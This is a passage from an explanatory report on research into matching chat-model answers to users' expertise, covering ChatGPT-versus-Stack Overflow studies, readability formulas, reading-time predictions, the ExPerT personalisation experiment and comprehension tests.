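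In the October version, OpenAI also says that personalisation must never override any principle above the guideline level, and commits to giving ChatGPT's users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. Under these rules, a model could explain a medicine in simpler words to someone who seems to be a beginner, but could not leave out a dangerous interaction with another drug.

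## What readers say, and whether matched answers help them

Researchers need to study readers to find out whether an answer is clearer to them or improves their understanding, because readability scores and word counts only describe the text. Most studies ask readers for their opinion, and far fewer test what they understood.

### Developers' ratings of early ChatGPT answers

Two early studies asked programmers to compare Stack Overflow answers with answers from the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT and got opposite results.

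In *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance*, Kabir, Hassan and colleagues (2023) gave 30 Java developers ten questions each. Every question came with ChatGPT's answer and the accepted or most popular human answer, and the developers did not know which was which.

| Share of 300 ratings | ChatGPT | Equal | Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| More readable | 54% | 19% | 27% |
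| More informative | 60% | 13% | 27% |
| Preferred overall | 68% | not an option | 32% |

"Readable" can mean more here than readability formulas measure. One question in the wider set was about how to read and write the Windows registry from Java. The most popular human answer included 386 lines of code copied from another project, without explaining how it worked, while ChatGPT gave two short examples with a sentence introducing each. The researchers preferred ChatGPT's answer because it was clearer, a judgment that had little to do with sentence length or syllable counts.

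Developers' preferences correlated strongly with their ratings of readability (0.70) and informativeness (0.73), but only weakly with whether they thought ChatGPT's answer was correct (0.26). The majority judged 30 of the 32 ChatGPT answers correct, so correctness could seldom decide between the two answers, and the weak correlation doesn't mean that developers didn't care about it. Readability and informativeness also correlated with each other (0.73), so both ratings may reflect one general impression. Two thirds of the developers had only one or two years' experience with Java, and more experienced developers might have chosen differently.

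In the other study, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues labelled ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions sentence by sentence and found errors in 52% of the answers. They counted 77% as verbose, meaning that an answer contained redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary information. The most common kind of excess was redundant sentences, which repeated the question or another part of the answer. How-to answers were verbose more often (87%) than debugging answers (60%). ChatGPT's answers averaged 266 tokens, only about a quarter more than the accepted answers' 214. The researchers didn't label the human answers, so the study doesn't show how many of those would count as verbose by the same standard.

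Twelve programmers then compared 56 pairs of answers. They preferred the human answer 65% of the time and ChatGPT's 35%. They rated the human answers higher for correctness (4.4 out of 5 against 3.2), usefulness (4.2 against 3.4) and conciseness (4.2 against 3.7). They rated the two about equal for comprehensiveness.

The share of wrong answers probably explains most of the difference between the studies. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions these programmers saw, and every programmer tested code from at least one answer. They also identified ChatGPT's answer 81% of the time, so their opinion of ChatGPT may have influenced their choices.

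### How readers come to prefer a wrong or wordy answer

The programmers missed the errors in 39% of the wrong answers. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were wrong, compared with the roughly 63% expected if they had ignored correctness entirely. They preferred only about 20 ChatGPT answers, so the difference could be chance. Either way, their preferences did little to screen out errors.

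A reader can see immediately whether an answer is well organised and covers the whole question, but finding a mistake may require running the code or reading long documentation. Readers therefore tend to treat clarity as a sign of correctness. Seven of the twelve said that ChatGPT's logical explanations and easy-to-read solutions had made them believe wrong answers, and one said of its style, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something".

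Extra length can persuade readers in a similar way. A second solution takes a few seconds to read and reassures someone who cannot tell whether the first will work. The programmers noticed that ChatGPT's answers were less concise, but some still chose them because they were comprehensive.

The error rate is for a 2023 model, and current models make far fewer such mistakes. But readers still find it just as hard to check a fluent answer, so their ratings remain weak evidence that the answer is right. In both studies, the raters had not asked the questions themselves, so neither study shows whether an answer suited its asker.

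### Do readability formulas agree with readers?

The *ELI-Why* explanations were both rated by people and scored with readability formulas, and the scores suggest why raters so often mistook the intended level. The explanations averaged 54 on Reading Ease for elementary readers, 46 for high-school readers and 35 for graduates, with a standard deviation of about 14 at each level. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random elementary explanation scores as easier than a random high-school one only 66% of the time, and easier than a random graduate one 82% of the time. Joshi and colleagues note that most of the scores fall between high-school and college level, which broadly matches the raters' judgements.

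Agreement on individual texts is looser. Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025), in *Readability Reconsidered*, compared many measures with the levels that people had assigned. They used Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of texts:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ √(pairs that differ in score × pairs that differ in level)

The table gives some of their results for the *ELI-Why* explanations, with the sign of Reading Ease reversed so that a higher number always means better agreement.

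| Measure | GPT-4's explanations | Explanations from the web |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Average sentence length | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Reading Ease | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| SMOG | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 0.49 | 0.73 |

If the three levels are equally common, two thirds of all pairs differ in level. Reading Ease then puts about 71% of those pairs in the right order at a tau of 0.35 and about 86% at a tau of 0.58, compared with 50% for guessing. The formulas measure something that readers notice, but they are better at separating forum posts from research papers than at separating explanations by one model. Most comparisons in the Stack Overflow experiment are of the second, harder kind.

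For GPT-4's explanations, counting words works better than either formula. GPT-4 writes more for advanced readers, so its longer explanations are usually more advanced. Raters may also take length as a sign of difficulty.

Belem and colleagues also examined the reasons raters gave for their judgements of 90 explanations. Raters mentioned wording or terminology for 72 of them, the amount of detail for 37, sentence structure for 34, links to what schools teach at each level for 28, and examples or analogies for 11. They thus mentioned wording about twice as often as sentence structure, whereas sentence length accounted for most of the Flesch-Kincaid difference between Ehara's simplified and original newspaper articles.

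Unlike a readability formula, a rater can take into account when a topic is taught. One rater justified a high level by saying that the concept comes up in undergraduate chemistry, which would be true however simply it was explained. The subject may also have lowered some ratings. When raters thought an explanation meant for older readers was elementary, the question tended to resemble those on the Reddit forum for simple explanations. Joshi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 oversimplifies its answers to such questions, but the raters may partly have been judging the question rather than the answer.

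### Measured and predicted reading times

A model that agrees well with human ratings may still predict poorly how much effort a text takes to read. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) compared readability scores with adults' eye movements, controlling for differences in content. For both native and non-native speakers, traditional formulas, commercial systems used in education and frontier language models all predicted reading ease poorly compared with the word properties that psycholinguists normally use.

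*The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (Cekini, Biondi and colleagues, October 2026) compared 496 news articles with versions that GPT-5.6 Terra had rewritten to contain the same facts. The reading times are predictions from a model that the researchers trained on eye-tracking records from other texts, not measurements of people reading either version.

| | Original | Rewritten | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
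| Predicted total time | 117.1 s | 115.6 s | −1.2% |
| Predicted time per word | 229.9 ms | 233.4 ms | +1.6% |
| Words | 511 | 496 | −2.7% |
| Letters per word | 4.95 | 5.25 | +6.1% |

The rewritten articles took slightly less time to read because they were shorter. Each word took slightly longer, mostly in articles where the rewriting introduced longer and rarer words. A more varied vocabulary was also associated with longer reading times per word. The words in the rewritten articles were easier to predict from context, which limited the increase.

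All of these differences are statistically significant, but the ones in reading time are tiny. The prediction model's typical error on a text is 15 to 16 milliseconds per word, more than four times the predicted difference between the two versions. Averaging over 496 pairs largely cancels random errors, but it would not remove a consistent error on machine-written text, which could exist because the model was trained only on data from people reading human writing.

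The Flesch-Kincaid formula might exaggerate the difference. If the original articles average 1.6 syllables per word and syllables increase in proportion to letters, the rewritten versions would have about 0.1 more syllables per word. With sentences of the same length, that would add 1.1 grades, while reading time rises by 3.5 milliseconds per word. An increase of 1.1 grades is more than a third of the gap between Ehara's advanced and elementary articles.

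### Satisfaction with matched answers

Park and colleagues published the most direct recent test of matching, ExPerT, in July 2026. The system estimates a user's expertise, then prompts the chat model to adjust the detail, terminology and conceptual complexity of its answers.

The 40 students in the study researched three topics, one each in chemistry, computer science and business, for 25 minutes per topic. For each question they saw two unlabelled answers from a version of GPT-4o, one ordinary and one written for their level of expertise. Average satisfaction was 3.71 out of 5 for the ordinary answers and 4.36 for the adjusted ones. But in this part of the study the model used the students' own ratings of their expertise, which they had just given, so the 0.65 increase applies to a system that already knows how users rate themselves.

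Sixteen of the students later rated three GPT-5.3 answers to each of 522 questions they had asked before. Average satisfaction was 3.59 when the model was given no information about the student's expertise, 4.01 when it was given the self-reported level and 3.98 when it was given the inferred level. The table breaks these results down by the students' own rating of their expertise.

| Self-reported level | Questions | No level given | Self-reported | Inferred |
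|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 291 | 3.60 | 4.08 | 4.02 |
| Beginner | 72 | 3.49 | 4.15 | 3.96 |
| Intermediate | 90 | 3.66 | 3.67 | 3.83 |
| Proficient | 44 | 3.57 | 3.89 | 3.91 |
| Expert | 25 | 3.52 | 4.28 | 4.12 |

Novices and experts both preferred the adjusted answers, but telling the model that the user was intermediate made no difference. This is consistent with the model's default answers already suiting intermediate users. In *ELI-Why*, GPT-4's default explanations were also closest in Reading Ease to its high-school explanations.

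The first Freiburg experiment was convincing because it had a control group whose expert saw random ratings. This study had no such group, so some of the improvement could come from the extra writing instructions rather than from matching the user's level. The result for intermediate users counts against this, since their answers were also written with extra instructions, but the instructions differed by level and may not have been equally good.

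Data from ordinary use, however, suggest that novices do not want simpler answers. In *Speaking the Right Language*, Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo label the expertise of both sides in 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. It classed 64% of the users as novices and 77% of Copilot's contributions as proficient or expert. Satisfaction was higher with expert-level replies, whatever the user's level.

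But a language model also estimated users' satisfaction from the conversation. A vague or unhelpful reply would probably get a low expertise label and leave the user dissatisfied, so the expertise labels may partly measure reply quality. The same objection applies to the finding that replies below the user's level went with lower satisfaction, especially in complex tasks.

Users also wrote more when Copilot's level was close to their own, which Palta and colleagues treat as greater engagement. This may or may not be good, since extra follow-up questions were associated with less learning in the first Freiburg experiment.

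Studies that vary the text give better support for matching. August, Lo and colleagues (2024), in a paper also called *Know Your Audience*, gave general readers summaries of scientific papers, written at different levels of complexity. Plain summaries were better for people who knew little about the topic, and more complex ones for people who knew more. The plain versions often contained less information, and readers who knew the topic were more likely to skip parts of them. The researchers recommend the plainest language only for people who know very little.

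In Joshi and colleagues' second experiment, adults with different levels of education said whether an explanation told them something new that connected with what they already knew. Explanations that people had collected from the web did this about 20% more often than GPT-4's. For physics graduates, GPT-4's graduate-level explanations did so on only 19% of the questions. Some of these graduates probably already knew why the sky is blue, so harder wording would not have told them anything new.

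### Tests of understanding

Readers who are more satisfied with an answer may not have understood it any better. Park and colleagues gave their students a nine-question quiz after the tasks, but every student had seen both kinds of answer, so the quiz cannot show whether adjusted answers teach more.

*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), from Google, is the largest study to test understanding. In it, 4,563 people read either an original text or a language model's simplified version, which was meant to keep the content. The 31 texts came from fields such as medicine, law and finance. Readers of the simplified versions scored 3.9 percentage points higher on multiple-choice questions and rated their text 0.33 points easier on a five-point scale. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the simplification caused the improvement.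 This result supports plain writing for general readers. It does not show whether the level should vary with the reader, because everyone in the simplified group read the same version of a given text.

*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) found that language models' explanations, though rated highly by a model acting as judge, helped learners no more than working things out for themselves. The paper attributes this lack of benefit to wordiness, which made the explanations take more effort to follow than the task itself. Short expert explanations focused on the central rule did help learners who had started out with better results. These subgroup comparisons were exploratory, but they fit the expertise reversal effect known in educational psychology, in which methods that help novices can hinder people who know more.

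The measured benefit of explanations also depends on the kind of test. In *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming* (2026), students who received diverse explanations got 88.8% of multiple-choice questions right, compared with 87.8% for students who received generic ones. Scores this high left little room for a difference. On questions that students answered in their own words, those with diverse explanations did 7.7% better. Giving students a choice of explanations may be safer than guessing which one they need.

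None of these experiments varied a chat model's answer to fit each asker and then tested what the asker had understood. The best evidence that matching improves understanding still comes from Freiburg, where human experts wrote the answers.

### Should an answer be as hard as the question?

Comparing the difficulty of questions and answers is a good test of fit only if people who ask harder-worded questions know more, harder answers serve them better, and the difficulty scores match how hard readers find the text.

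Reasonable evidence supports giving more advanced answers to people who know more. Readers prefer this when researchers vary the text, and ExPerT's users preferred it when the model had information about their level. Readability scores match readers' judgments well enough to detect large differences across many texts, but not to judge a single answer.

The weakest part of the assumption is that people's wording shows how much they know. One computer science student typed "Tell me everything that you know about priority scheduling and multilevel queue scheduling" and rated their own expertise at the highest level. GPT-4.1, given only the text, classed the student as a novice because it treated the broad request as a sign of unfamiliarity. Given all of a student's questions on a topic, but no examples the student had already rated, a model was off by an average of 1.31 levels on the five-level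 scale, which is worse than calling everyone a novice.

Pasted text makes the problem much worse. Suppose a beginner writes "Why does my code not work? It stops here.", which has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of about −2. If the beginner then pastes an error message that the scoring program counts as one sentence of 40 words with 2.5 syllables each, the grade of the whole question rises to 17, though the beginner knows no more than before. In the Stack Overflow experiment, code and error messages stayed in the questions, so a model could improve its correlation by writing dense answers to beginners who pasted them.

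Park and colleagues' prompt includes a warning that novices may copy technical terms from elsewhere, such as class notes. But their chatbot did not allow pasting, so the study could not show how well this warning works on a pasted error message. A system that records typing would detect that the user had not typed the message, but an ordinary chat model receives only the finished text and has to infer which words are the asker's own.

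If the pasted error is Python's "utf-8 codec can't decode byte 0xff in position 0", the file is probably in another text format, UTF-16. A good answer for this beginner would explain that in plain words and show where to add `encoding="utf-16"` in the line that opens the file. That answer would be far easier to read than the question, so it would score as a poor match on the mean absolute gap.
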